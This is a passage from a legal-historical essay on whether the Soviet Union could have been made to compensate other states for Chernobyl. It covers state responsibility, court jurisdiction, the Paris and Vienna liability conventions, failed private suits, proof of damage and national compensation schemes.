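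That defence works better against a specific duty to notify than against a general duty of care. Norbert Pelzer, writing in the same volume, describes the IAEA's non-binding technical recommendations as "internationally recognised yardsticks" for judging national laws and practice. A claimant could have used the 1985 guidelines in the same way, as evidence of what a careful government would do.

Soviet lawyers could also have answered a British complaint about containment by pointing out that Britain's older Magnox stations had no containment building either. This would have been a reasonable answer, since the Trail Smelter tribunal had drawn on a dispute in which Missouri failed to stop Illinois from polluting a river, partly because Missouri was doing the same thing. But it would not have excused the decision to run an unauthorised experiment with the safety systems disabled.

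In public, Soviet officials made a different argument. Malone reports that in June 1986 they said Moscow owed nothing because the media, consumers and foreign governments had caused the agricultural losses by their reaction to the accident. This argument disputes the cause of the damage but does not address whether the Soviet Union had broken international law.

The general defence that running a power station is lawful would have been weak. Michael Akehurst, a British international lawyer, wrote in a 1985 article that Van Dyke quotes that a state may lawfully operate a smelter, but it does not follow that every discharge of fumes is lawful. The same reasoning applies to a reactor. The Soviet Union's strongest defence was therefore to insist on proof of negligence and challenge the claimant to obtain it.

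### What scholars have concluded

In the most direct verdict from the time, Malone wrote that the Soviet Union was "certainly responsible" for the damage under international law, although she thought a claimant was very unlikely to recover anything. Her certainty is hard to reconcile with the rest of her article, which leaves the standard of liability open and describes the duty to notify as at best an emerging rule. Her argument about negligence is more persuasive because it does not depend on strict liability.

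Boyle describes the customary duty as taking "adequate steps to control and regulate" sources of serious cross-border harm. On this view, the Soviet Union would be responsible for poor regulation and supervision, but not for the fallout alone. Kiss sees no special gap in the law for nuclear accidents and applies the ordinary rules of state responsibility. He traces the duty not to harm other states from Trail Smelter through Corfu Channel and Stockholm to the present. But several of his authorities came after Chernobyl, including the International Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Court said there that the general obligation to respect the environment of other states "is now part" of international law, which leaves open whether it already was in 1986.

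Van Dyke makes the strongest claim, that a specific duty to compensate for nuclear injuries is "now certainly part of customary international law". "Certainly" is too strong. Custom depends on what states do and on whether they believe the law requires it, and after the worst nuclear accident no state claimed compensation and the Soviet Union offered none. This does not disprove the duty, since governments may stay silent for practical reasons and Britain expressly reserved its rights.

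Pelzer concentrates on the "shortcomings" of nuclear law in 1986 and on the treaties that followed. He disagrees with Kiss less than he first appears to, because the special treaties on nuclear accidents could have many gaps while the general rules on state responsibility still applied. Phillip Trimble's objection in 1986 was more fundamental, because he denied that customary law made states responsible for cross-border pollution at all. His position has held up the least well of those that scholars took at the time.

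### How the law has moved since

The International Law Commission completed two relevant sets of articles in 2001. Its articles on state responsibility define a wrongful act as an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations. They do not require wrongful intent. The second set, on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, requires states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or reduce the risk of it, and to notify other states of an emergency without delay. Neither set is a treaty, though courts and governments often treat the articles on state responsibility as a statement of customary law.

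In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should bear the loss when prevention fails. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault. The Commission's work on liability for lawful but dangerous activities, which began in 1978, ended without making states themselves strictly liable for the harm.

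The International Court has since confirmed the due diligence standard. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on their shared river, it held that the customary duty to prevent harm originates in due diligence. States must also assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that could cause significant harm across a border. They must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate under a river treaty, but Argentina did not prove unlawful pollution and received no compensation.

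In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' obligations in respect of climate change, the Court confirmed that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. It held that the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate is "stringent" because the threat is serious. A state that breaches the duty may owe full reparation, including compensation where there is a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the damage. The opinion is not binding and does not deal with reactor accidents, but it would be difficult to argue that a government may be lax about a reactor that can contaminate a continent.

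If the same accident happened today, a claim would be stronger on the merits. The claimant would no longer have to persuade a court that the no-harm rule exists, and could cite clear authority that a state must supervise dangerous plants as well as regulate them. Most states with nuclear power have also accepted an express duty to notify under a convention of September 1986. The claimant would still have to prove a lack of care, because the law has settled on due diligence rather than strict liability for states.

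These changes would not have helped a government that revived its old claim, since international tribunals judge conduct by the law in force at the time. But even by the standards of 1986, the Soviet Union would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. State employees had disabled safety systems to complete a test, and the government's own spokesman had admitted that they lacked the necessary precautions. A claimant would probably have had the stronger argument on negligence, but it could not have been confident of winning before a court that had never decided a comparable case.

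## Why no court or liability treaty could be used

A government willing to argue that the Soviet Union had been negligent still needed a tribunal to decide the claim. The obvious choice was the International Court of Justice in The Hague, but it could not hear a case against the Soviet Union without Soviet consent. The treaties on nuclear liability did not apply either. Private claimants brought cases in West Germany and Austria, but those whose cases reached a ruling lost.

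### The International Court and arbitration

A state can accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction by filing a general declaration. Any other state that has filed one can then sue it, subject to any conditions either has attached. Britain, Sweden and Austria had filed declarations by 1986, but the Soviet Union never had, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in May, so they could not use their declarations to sue it. West Germany had not filed one either, and Germany did so only in 2008. It was also a bad time to ask a superpower to submit to the Court. The United States had announced in October 1985 that it was withdrawing its acceptance, because the Court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American aid to rebels there.

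Some treaties provide for disputes about them to go to the International Court of Justice. Of the treaties that bound the Soviet Union, the 1979 convention on air pollution was closest to the subject, but it only requires the parties to negotiate or use another method that both accept. A state can also consent to the Court's jurisdiction after a dispute has begun. Albania sent a letter that the Court treated as consent in the Corfu Channel case, but the Soviet government had no reason to write one.

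Arbitration also required Soviet consent. The Trail Smelter arbitrators had authority only because Canada and the United States had signed a treaty appointing them. The Soviet Union would have had to sign a similar agreement over a debt it denied. The UN General Assembly could have asked the International Court for an advisory opinion without Soviet consent, but the opinion would not have obliged anyone to pay. In May 1986, Swedish officials looked into suing the Soviet Union and thought they probably could not, according to a Reuters dispatch cited by Malone.

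### The Paris and Vienna conventions in 1986

The nuclear liability conventions, by contrast, let victims sue the operator of a plant directly. Governments designed them to protect the nuclear industry as well as the public. Julia Schwartz explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's volume that the fear of unlimited claims was discouraging companies from building or supplying nuclear plants. Victims would also have struggled to prove which of many companies had caused an accident. Governments therefore made the operator alone liable, without proof of fault, and in exchange limited the amount and duration of its liability. The limits largely followed what insurers were prepared to cover.

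Western European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963 followed the same principles but was open to countries elsewhere. Both require the operator to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims and must treat foreign victims the same as domestic ones. The other member states enforce the judgments. The limit on liability depends on having one country's courts hear all the claims, since a court in a second country would not know how much of the money the first had already awarded.

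The Paris and Vienna Conventions differed mainly in how much an operator could be liable for. The Paris Convention set a normal maximum of 15 million Special Drawing Rights, an International Monetary Fund unit worth slightly more than a dollar in 1986, while the Vienna Convention set only a minimum. Most Paris members had also joined a supplementary convention, signed in Brussels in 1963, under which governments added public money if the operator's share ran out.

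In 1986 the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris Convention nor the Vienna Convention, and neither covered an accident in a country that was not a member. The Paris Convention had 14 members, including Britain, West Germany, Italy, Sweden, Norway and Finland. Austria and Switzerland had signed it but not ratified it. The Vienna Convention, which had come into force only in 1977, had ten members, and Yugoslavia was the only one in Europe.

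### What a farmer could have recovered

Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would not have helped a dairy farmer in Bavaria or a sheep farmer in Wales. On the usual reading, the convention covered damage only in its members' territory or on the high seas, and West Germany and Britain were members of the Paris Convention instead. Schwartz quotes Vanda Lamm, another specialist in nuclear law, on the belief, which became common after the accident, that if the Soviet Union had joined the Vienna Convention, foreign victims "would at least have had a chance to receive ...". Soviet membership alone would have given that chance to farmers in Yugoslavia, which was a member.

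The British government's explanation, that the Soviet Union had not joined the liability conventions, was therefore incomplete. Britain had not joined the Vienna Convention either. Jeremy Suttenberg notes in *Who Pays?* (2016) that a country outside the OECD needs every member's consent to join the Paris Convention, so the Soviet Union could not simply have joined it.

If all three countries had belonged to the Vienna Convention, the two farmers would have sued the operator in a Soviet court. They would not have had to prove negligence, and the operator could not have relied on state immunity to avoid a trial. But the convention covered only death, injury and lost or damaged property, unless Soviet law allowed more. The Bavarian farmer could have argued that he had lost property if he had poured away contaminated milk. The Welsh farmer would have had a harder case if his lambs were healthy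 but he could not sell them for some months, because his main loss was income. Neither could have counted on recovering the cost of precautions such as clean fodder, because the convention did not mention such costs until governments amended it in 1997.

Even a farmer who won a claim might have received very little. The convention's minimum of 5 million gold dollars was worth about 143,000 ounces of gold, which Schwartz puts at roughly $50 million in modern money. In May 1986 Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day, according to Malone. At that rate, their losses alone would have reached that sum in about 15 days.

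Foreign farmers would also have had to share any compensation with Soviet victims. The Soviet authorities reported paying evacuees $1.12 billion. If the evacuees had claimed that amount, the Soviet Union had chosen the lowest liability limit the convention allowed, and the court had divided the money in proportion to losses, every claimant would have received less than 5 per cent of what they had lost. A Welsh farmer who had lost £1,000 would have received less than £45. The Soviet Union could have set a higher limit, or none, but the convention did not require it to.

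A government could still have claimed the rest from the Soviet Union, because the Vienna Convention does not affect any rights states have under general international law. Suttenberg, a lawyer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, considers a modern example in which a privately owned French reactor contaminates the Black Forest and the clean-up costs more than the operator can pay. He thinks Germany should win a claim against France for the remainder, but probably only after years of complicated litigation. In 1986 a government would again have needed Soviet consent to bring such a claim to court.

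### Suits in national courts

Some victims tried their own countries' courts instead. Malone records that an Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union for $730 in May 1986 and that a Belgian farmer announced a suit for $1,500. A Dutch insurance company commissioned advice on whether it could sue under Dutch, Soviet or international law.

These claimants faced state immunity. By the 1980s most Western courts granted it for acts of government but not for commercial activities, while the Soviet Union claimed immunity for both. Running a power station could count as either, since both governments and private companies do it. A separate immunity protects embassies and other official property from seizure, so a claimant who won a judgment might still be unable to collect.

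In October 1986, taz reported a suit in West Germany on behalf of a six-year-old girl, but its outcome is unclear. A case that reached the local court in Bonn that year may have been hers. The early rulings in the Bonn case, reported in English as *Garden Contamination Case (1)* (1989), concerned how to deliver the court papers to the Soviet Union and whether its ambassador could be the defendant. The local court decided against the claimant on 29 September 1987, and the regional court upheld that decision on 14 December.

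In the regional court, the claimant relied on the German Atomic Energy Act together with the Paris Convention, under which the operator of a plant is liable. The court held that the operator of Chernobyl was a separate Soviet enterprise, not the Soviet state, and that the state was not responsible for the enterprise's debts merely because socialist countries ran their economies through state enterprises (Polakiewicz, *Deutsche Rechtsprechung in völkerrechtlichen Fragen 1988*, 1990). *Garden Contamination Case (2)* (1989) lists another question in the case, whether an individual could claim compensation because a state had failed to provide information about a nuclear accident.

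The German court's view of who ran the plant is open to doubt. A claimant in Austria later pointed out that the Soviet Union had told the IAEA it operated Chernobyl itself, through a ministry, and that an IAEA list from April 1986 named that ministry as the operator. But the Soviet Union had also described the station as a unit with its own legal personality, which gave the court some basis for treating the station and the state as separate.

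In Austria, two lawyers from Vienna who owned one hunting ground and leased another sued the Soviet Union for 38,380 schillings after the authorities banned shooting because of the radiation. They had spent 31,000 schillings on preventing damage by the extra game and lost 7,380 schillings' worth of roe deer that they could not shoot. They also wanted a declaration that the Soviet Union was liable for future losses. The lower courts found that they had no jurisdiction because the Soviet Union had no property in Vienna that a court could seize, and the land under its embassy and cultural institute did not count.

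The lawyers then asked the Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) to assign the case to an Austrian court, which it could do if suing abroad was impossible or unreasonable. It refused in January 1988, in *TE OGH 1988/1/13 3Nd511/87* (1988). The court reasoned that the Soviet Union would probably not enforce an Austrian judgment, since no treaty between the two countries required it to, and that the claimants had not shown that they could collect the money in Austria or elsewhere. The judges saw no point in a long and expensive trial that would almost certainly produce only a "worthless document". They dismissed as mere insinuation the claim that every Soviet judge would be biased, and thought even a difficult lawsuit in the Soviet Union more sensible than a useless one in Austria.

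The judges did not have to decide whether the Soviet Union was immune. They indicated that it would be immune from a claim that its officials had failed to inspect the plant properly, but perhaps not from a claim based on owning or running the plant. They also left open whether private people could sue a foreign state over such an accident, or whether only their government could seek reparation.

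A former head of an Austrian women's disaster-relief organisation wanted a declaration that the Soviet Union would be liable if the radiation later harmed her health. Austria's Supreme Court refused her first application in 1988 on the ground that she could reasonably sue in the Soviet Union. She then wrote twice to the Soviet embassy in Vienna to ask which Soviet court was responsible, but received no answer. The Austrian embassy in Moscow consulted a well-known local lawyer and reported that Soviet courts did not grant such declarations. She would have to prove actual damage, its amount and its cause, and could not rely on liability without fault.

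The information about fault may have been incomplete. The Soviet Union had no special law on nuclear liability, but its general civil law made enterprises liable without fault for harm caused by especially dangerous activities. A claimant could have argued that this covered a reactor, but the argument would not have helped this claimant because she had not yet fallen ill.

She applied again, and in January 1989 the Oberster Gerichtshof refused again in *TE OGH 1989/1/31 5Nd501/89* (1989). It held that she had shown that suing in the Soviet Union would be difficult, but not that its courts would deny her justice. She had suggested that Austrian courts could seize Soviet ships on the Danube to cover her legal costs, but the judges wanted specific evidence of property that could also satisfy a later award of damages. She objected that the court had not asked for such evidence in a case against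 Czechoslovakia, where it accepted that the country had seizable property in Austria. The judges replied only by citing a critical commentary on that decision. The court's summary of its case law, *RS OGH 1989/1/31 5Nd501/89* (1989), shows that in April 1989 it again refused to hold a trial that would produce only a worthless judgment, this time in a suit to stop Czechoslovakia building the Temelín nuclear power station. Later applicants fared better on enforcement. In 2002 the court thought that a claimant might be able to seize the defendant's property in Austria, and in 2004 an applicant produced a legal opinion that an Austrian judgment could be enforced in England.

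These decisions could also have made it harder for Austria to claim on behalf of its citizens. Soviet lawyers could have quoted Austria's highest court to argue that victims should sue in the Soviet Union before their government took up their case. Austria could have replied that the embassy had not even told a claimant which court to use.

### Claiming without a court

The lack of a court cannot fully explain why no government claimed compensation. States settle many disputes by diplomacy, and a court judgment did not guarantee payment, as Britain had found with Albania. Canada obtained a payment from the Soviet Union without a court judgment after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite crashed on Canadian territory in 1978. Both countries had joined a treaty on damage from space objects, but the treaty's commission could issue a binding decision only if both sides agreed. Canada's advantage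 over the European governments in 1986 was a written rule, accepted by the Soviet Union, that made a state liable without proof of fault.

A court would still have strengthened the Europeans' position in negotiations. A government that may lose in court has a reason to settle, but the Soviet Union could refuse every request without legal risk. West Germany may have learned this early. Malone, relying on the Reuters dispatch of May 1986, says the West German government demanded that the Soviet Union pay for farmers' losses, because German law required the government to compensate them. The government's report in November mentioned a Soviet refusal but no formal demand, so the demand Malone describes was probably a public statement or an informal approach.

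The lack of a court better explains why nobody could force the Soviet Union to pay than why no government formally asked it to. Sending a diplomatic note would have cost almost nothing. In July 1986 the American state of Oregon announced that it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables, although it was no more likely than Britain or Sweden to win a court judgment.

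## Proving and pricing the damage

Oregon could put an exact figure on its bill because it wanted only the cost of some tests. A European government would have had to put a value on food that farmers destroyed or could not sell, precautions, and cancers that might appear decades later. For each loss, it would have had to show that the fallout caused it, how large it was, and that international law allowed a state to recover it.

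The Soviet government disputed the cause of the damage from the start. Norbert Pelzer describes its arguments in a January 1987 article, published in English in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin number 39* (1987). Austria and Britain had put forward claims to protect their legal positions, which suggests that Austria too had reserved its rights in some way. The Soviet government replied that the radioactivity came from Western nuclear plants and that Western authorities had caused the damage themselves by taking precautions.

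Pelzer thought the story about Western plants would be fairly easy to refute. Swedish analysts had traced the cloud, and the Soviet Union had announced the accident. The caesium was also evidence. Reactors release caesium-134 as well as caesium-137, and caesium-134 has a half-life of only two years, so its presence in a Welsh lamb pointed to a recent reactor release rather than the bomb tests of the early 1960s. The Soviet argument had some force only near a plant such as Sellafield in Cumbria, where part of the caesium in the soil was older than the accident.

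### Food that farmers could not sell

Contaminated food was the easiest loss to prove, since an inspector could measure the radioactivity in a churn of milk or a carcass. In *Haftungsproblematik bei Reaktorunfällen* (1986), a written answer to the Green party in parliament, the West German government said that victims could usually prove contamination of their property without difficulty.

Market prices showed how much farmers and reindeer owners had lost. When Swedish inspectors rejected a reindeer carcass, the government paid the owner what the meat would have sold for. British farmers could move sheep out of the restricted areas if they marked them, but marked sheep sold for less than unmarked sheep of similar breeds. The difference was a reasonable measure of the farmer's loss, even though the contamination would clear after a few months on clean pasture.

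Whether a state could recover such losses depended on how directly they followed from the accident. In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), a judgment on what Nicaragua owed Costa Rica, the International Court of Justice restated a 1928 principle that reparation should, as far as possible, recreate the situation that would probably have existed without the unlawful act. But reparation covers only losses with a sufficiently direct and certain link to that act, as the Court repeated in its climate opinion.

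This test does not exclude purely economic loss (lost income without injury or property damage), but it makes distant losses hard to recover. A dairy farmer who poured away contaminated milk had a strong case. Dutch spinach growers, who lost money because people stopped eating spinach, had a weaker one. West German travel agents who specialised in Eastern Europe lost customers, but the Trail Smelter arbitrators had rejected a similar claim from local businesses as too remote. Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland lost sales when the European Community stopped importing food from Eastern Europe for a month, so even a grower with a clean crop could have lost a month's income.

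West German law made a similar distinction. The Atomic Energy Act gave victims of a foreign reactor accident a right to compensation for damaged property, destroyed or seized products, restrictions on milk and direct damage to a business. Vegetable growers whose losses came from official limits received ex gratia payments under separate guidelines, as did the travel agents if the accident had brought them close to insolvency. Soviet lawyers could have asked why Moscow should be legally obliged to cover losses that the West German government had compensated only out of fairness. A claimant could have answered that international law does not depend on one country's statute.

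States also risked claiming twice for the same loss. According to Zeidan's *State Responsibility and Liability for Environmental Damage Caused by Nuclear Accidents* (2012), damage qualifies for compensation only if nobody has already compensated it. By the end of 1986 many farmers had received money from their own governments. Those governments could have claimed for what they had spent, but they would then have had to defend whom they had paid and how much.

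### Food limits and the cost of precautions

Many farmers lost money because their produce exceeded an intervention level, the amount of radioactivity at which an authority restricts food, grazing or trade. Authorities chose very different levels, even for the same food:

| Authority and date | Food | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| West German federal recommendation, May 1986 | Milk | 500 Bq of iodine-131 per litre |
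| State of Hesse, May 1986 | Milk | 20 Bq of iodine-131 per litre |
| European Community, from 30 May 1986 | Imported milk and baby food | 370 Bq of caesium per kg |
| European Community, from 30 May 1986 | Other imported food | 600 Bq of caesium per kg |
| Britain, 1986 | Sheep meat | 1,000 Bq of caesium per kg |
| Norway, 1986 | Meat | 600 Bq of caesium per kg |
| Norway, from November 1986 | Reindeer meat | 6,000 Bq of caesium per kg |
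| Sweden, 1986 | Reindeer meat | 300 Bq of caesium-137 per kg |
| Sweden, from June 1987 | Reindeer meat | 1,500 Bq of caesium-137 per kg |

Milk with 100 becquerels of iodine per litre was therefore fit to drink under the federal recommendation but not in Hesse. The European Community's rule bound its members but covered only imports from outside the Community. No binding international standard set how much radioactivity a country should accept in its own farmers' produce.

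The West German government admitted to parliament in November 1986 that the conflicting limits, at home and abroad, had left many people feeling abandoned by the authorities. It also said that its existing powers had not been enough to impose a uniform approach across the country.

The Swedish limits would have given a defendant the clearest example of a loss that followed from the authorities' decisions as well as from the accident. In February 1987, when the limit was 300 becquerels per kilogram, inspectors would have rejected a reindeer carcass with 800. A herder could have sold the same meat that September, when the limit was 1,500. The authorities could have chosen the higher limit in February, and the herder would then have been able to sell the carcass.

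The limits were meant to ensure that people could eat anything in the shops without having to think about it, according to Moberg (2001), in *Kärnkraftsolyckan i Tjernobyl*. Neither limit marked the point at which meat became dangerous. The average Swede receives a radiation dose of about 4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert, the unit of dose) a year from natural sources, radon in houses and medical examinations. A kilogram of meat at the stricter limit would give an adult about 0.004 millisieverts, and a kilogram at the looser limit about 0.02, so someone would have had to eat roughly 50 kilograms at the looser limit to receive a single millisievert.

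This is why Pelzer took the Soviet argument about precautions more seriously than the one about Western plants. The Soviets argued that bans on vegetables, trade restrictions and advice to keep cattle indoors had broken the chain of causation between the reactor and the farmer's loss. Pelzer considered this a new problem. Before Chernobyl, lawyers had worried about how a cancer patient would prove the cause of the disease, but they had not considered that a farmer might have to prove the cause of a ban.

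A claimant's best answer was that the precautions were a reasonable response to a danger the Soviet Union had created. Governments had to act in the first days of May, when Moscow had told them almost nothing about what had escaped or how long the release would last. A limit that looked too strict by the autumn might have been sensible in May, and the Soviet Union could hardly object to caution that its silence had encouraged. This answer was strongest for the milk restrictions of early May and weaker for a limit still in force the following winter, after the Vienna meeting and months of measurements.

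The original nuclear liability treaties left national courts to decide whether to compensate the cost of precautions. Zeidan records that after the accident the Soviet Union suggested including these costs in future amendments. This was not an admission that it owed them for 1986, and a Soviet lawyer could have argued that the need for an amendment showed the existing treaties did not cover them. The amended treaties cover "reasonable measures", which must be proportionate given what people knew at the time. A measure is not reasonable merely because a government imposed it.

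The 2018 judgment supports this approach. Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland, and Costa Rica built a dyke to stop a river from diverting into one of them. Costa Rica bought more building material than it needed, and Nicaragua objected to paying for the surplus. The International Court of Justice awarded the full cost because the site was hard to reach and it was sensible to bring enough material at the start. European governments could make a similar case for cautious limits on milk. But the Court had given Costa Rica permission to protect the wetland before it built the dyke, and Nicaragua accepted that it might owe reasonable costs. No court had approved the milk limit in Hesse, and the Soviet Union did not accept that it owed anything.

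A claimant could have reduced the difficulty by asking for less. Sweden, for example, could have claimed only for reindeer above 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, because it would have rejected those animals under either of its limits. The claim would have left out some of the herders' losses, but the Soviet Union would have found it harder to blame the losses it did cover on Swedish strictness.

### Cancer in Sweden

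Illness raised the opposite problem. Few people would doubt that a state should pay for a fatal cancer it unlawfully caused in another country, but nobody could show which cancers the fallout had caused. Sweden is a good example because it had a large contaminated area and measured the radiation carefully.

The usual starting point is the collective dose, the sum of the doses that everyone in a population receives, measured in person-sieverts. A thousand people who each receive one millisievert have a collective dose of one person-sievert. In 1986 the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection made a "very tentative" estimate that the accident would eventually give Sweden's population 10,000 person-sieverts.

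Ten years later Moberg and Persson (1996), in *Tio år efter kärnkraftolyckan i Tjernobyl*, reduced this to about 6,000 person-sieverts, give or take 1,000. The total covers the fifty years to 2036, and the last forty were a projection. About 5,000 person-sieverts come from radioactive material on the ground. Scientists calculated that part from aerial surveys, soil samples and data on where people lived, allowing for the protection that buildings and snow provide. About 1,100 come from food, estimated from measurements of caesium in people's bodies, including those of some thirty employees whom the institute had measured regularly since 1959.

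To turn a collective dose into deaths, scientists multiply it by a risk factor. A common value is 5 per cent per sievert, which means one fatal cancer for every 20 person-sieverts:

6,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 300 deaths

The uncertainty in the dose gives a range of 250 to 350 deaths, and the first estimate of 10,000 person-sieverts would have given 500. The risk factor is also uncertain. It comes largely from studies of people who received much higher doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it assumes that risk is proportional to dose even when the dose is very small. UNSCEAR has declined to make such projections for people who received low doses from Chernobyl because it considers the uncertainties unacceptable, and a Soviet lawyer would have made the same objection to a compensation claim.

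Even if everyone accepted the figure of 300, those deaths would be too few to detect among Sweden's other cancer deaths. About 20,000 people die of cancer in Sweden each year, or roughly a million over fifty years, so the fallout would account for about 0.03 per cent of the total. Chance alone would make that total vary by about 1,000 in either direction, more than three times the number of deaths from the fallout. Changes in smoking, diet and medical treatment would have a far larger effect.

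The odds are only slightly better in the most contaminated areas. In Västernorrland, the county around Sundsvall, the average dose from the ground over fifty years is about 5 millisieverts. At the same risk factor, this adds one chance in 4,000 of dying from cancer. Roughly one Swede in five dies of cancer anyway, so the probability that the fallout caused a given resident's cancer death is about one in 800. Many courts require a claimant to show that a cause is more likely than not, which on these assumptions would take a dose of about 4 sieverts. That is 800 times the county average and could kill within weeks if received all at once.

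Moberg and Persson concluded that the deaths would be too few for researchers to detect, and in 2001 Moberg said it was extremely unlikely that anyone would ever observe an increase. Swedish epidemiologists have since reported slightly more cancer in the more contaminated northern parishes, although whether the fallout caused this is disputed. Even if a regional increase were proven, it would not show which patients would otherwise have stayed healthy.

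Researchers had no such difficulty with thyroid cancer among children in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. The disease is normally very rare in children, and these children had received much higher doses. At least 565 had developed it by the end of 1994. But they lived in what had been the Soviet Union, so their cases could not support a claim by Sweden or Britain.

Sweden could have claimed for the 300 deaths as a group, without naming any victims. That would have avoided the need to prove individual cases, but in 1986 the deaths were still a calculated forecast, and Zeidan includes actual damage among the conditions for compensation. The Trail Smelter arbitrators accepted approximate figures where the nature of the harm made exact ones impossible, but required clear and convincing evidence that the harm had occurred. A court following them could have estimated the value of a proven loss, but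 probably not the number of deaths.

Successful precautions made harm to health even harder to prove. By keeping milk off the market, authorities lowered the collective dose and so the number of cancers a government could cite. Stricter limits increased farmers' losses while weakening the evidence of danger to health that might have justified those losses.

### The West German government's position

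A government also had to consider what it had already told its own citizens. In the summer of 1986 the Greens asked the West German government what claims it expected from people whose health the accident had damaged. The government replied on 1 July that there was no health damage and that it therefore expected no justified claims.

The Greens also asked how cancer patients could prove that a particular reactor accident had made them ill, and whether the government would shift the burden of proof. The government acknowledged that cases are difficult when an illness appears after many years and can have other causes. It said courts would have to consider the patient's medical history, earlier exposure to radiation, distance from the accident in space and time, and comparable cases. But it refused to reverse the burden of proof, even in part, because this would lead to limitless liability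 and amount to general accident insurance. Experts at the OECD had repeatedly discussed the question without finding a general solution.

The West German government had reason to be cautious. The country had 21 nuclear power stations, whose operators had faced unlimited liability for accidents since August 1985. If the government had argued that Moscow should have to disprove a link between Chernobyl and a cancer case in Germany, lawyers could have used the same argument against a German power company.

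Its November report predicted no detectable harm to health, which still allowed for some people falling ill. The report provisionally estimated that the accident would give each person about 2 millisieverts of radiation over a lifetime, roughly as much as they receive from nature in one year. Measurements of people's bodies already suggested that the true figure would be clearly lower. Multiplying the provisional dose by West Germany's 61 million people and the risk factor used for Sweden would give about 6,000 deaths. Those deaths would have been just as hard to detect, but a government that wanted to claim for them could have made the calculation.

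The report also attributed losses in farming and business to the authorities' own precautions, much as the Soviet Union did. That sentence introduced a passage on government help for the victims and was probably not written with a compensation claim in mind.

A claim under the no-harm rule also required significant harm, and Malone cites a proposal to define pollution itself as interference above a legally significant threshold. West Germany could have relied on its economic losses to meet such a test, since they were large whatever the effect on health. It would have had to argue that destroying food was justified even though the radiation was too weak to cause detectable illness. That argument is defensible, because a government may reasonably act before it knows how serious a danger is. But the West German government, which wanted to keep its own reactors running, would have had to stress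 to a tribunal a danger it had played down to voters.

### Valuing a damaged environment

In 1986 no international court had put a price on damage to nature separately from the losses of the people who used it. The International Court of Justice first did so in the dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. According to a case note on *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, this was also only the third time the Court had awarded any compensation.

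Nicaragua had removed nearly 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares of protected wetland. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million, including $2.9 million for environmental damage. It valued what the wetland had provided, such as timber, clean air and wildlife habitat, partly by using prices from studies of other places, and added up the losses over fifty years. Nicaragua proposed $309 per hectare per year for twenty to thirty years, the rate Costa Rica paid its own landowners to protect habitats. This came to no more than $35,000.

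The judges rejected both methods. They doubted that everything in the wetland would take fifty years to recover, and noted that nobody had clear evidence of its condition before the damage. They also thought that a payment meant to persuade landowners to leave land alone did not show what a protected wetland was worth. Instead they made an "overall assessment" of the ecosystem. Their guide was Nicaragua's corrected version of Costa Rica's calculation, which came to $84,296. They found that this figure undervalued wildlife, raw materials and carbon absorption, and awarded $120,000 without showing how they arrived at the increase.

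Costa Rica also received $2,708 for restoring the wetland and $236,032 for its expenses. With interest, the total award was $378,891, less than 6 per cent of what it had asked for. Most of the shortfall came from claims with poor evidence or a weak link to Nicaragua's conduct. The International Court of Justice refused $3.1 million for staffing two police posts because they served general border security. It awarded the cost of satellite images only where they covered the disputed area, and a third of the cost of a UN report because only one of its three parts dealt with the damage. It also held that a state cannot recover its officials' ordinary salaries, which it would have paid anyway.

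Under these rules Sweden could probably have recovered the cost of hiring aircraft to map the fallout, but not the normal wages of the scientists who analysed the results. It would have had better evidence than Costa Rica had of conditions before the damage, because it had been measuring caesium for decades. But its forests were still standing, and Moberg and Persson report that the caesium was too dilute to cause any detectable harm to plants or animals in Sweden.

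Sweden's main loss was in what people could hunt, catch and gather. In the autumn of 1987, fish in about 14,000 lakes contained more than 1,500 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram. In the lakes where the level in fish fell most slowly, it might take nearly thirty years to halve. Many Swedes enjoyed hunting, fishing, picking berries and being outdoors less than before. The Court could in principle include such losses in its overall assessment without an exact price for each lake. It would still need evidence that the lakes had become less useful, and the figure of 14,000 depends on the 1,500-becquerel limit, which the Swedish authorities chose.

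## How governments paid their own farmers

Governments paid their farmers without waiting for these questions of proof to be settled. Less than four weeks after the explosion, West Germany adopted rules for compensating farmers. Britain opened a scheme for sheep farmers in July 1986, and Sweden and Norway compensated herders for reindeer meat they had banned from sale. Each government could have claimed these payments from Moscow as its own loss. But the payments may also have satisfied the people most likely to demand such a claim.

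### West Germany's Atomic Energy Act

Section 38(2) of West Germany's Atomic Energy Act already gave people who suffered damage in the country a claim on the federal government if they could not obtain adequate compensation from a foreign operator. On 1 July 1986 the government told the Greens that liability for Chernobyl lay with the foreign party that had caused the damage. It described the payments as protection the state granted to its own citizens and others with the same status, and said that only Switzerland had a comparable rule.

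The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin number 38* (1986) sets out the conditions for compensation from the West German government. A foreign nuclear installation had to have caused the damage, the victim had to have suffered it in West Germany, and the compensation available under the foreign law had to be considerably less than German law would provide. The federal government would pay no more than DM 1 billion in total. German law also required the accident to be an "adequate" cause of the loss, which rules out consequences too unusual to attribute to it.

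Officials could have read the condition about foreign law strictly and made each farmer try the Soviet courts first, as Austria's Supreme Court later expected its own claimants to do. The bulletin's German correspondent thought private suits never had much chance. The government evidently agreed, because it began paying within weeks.

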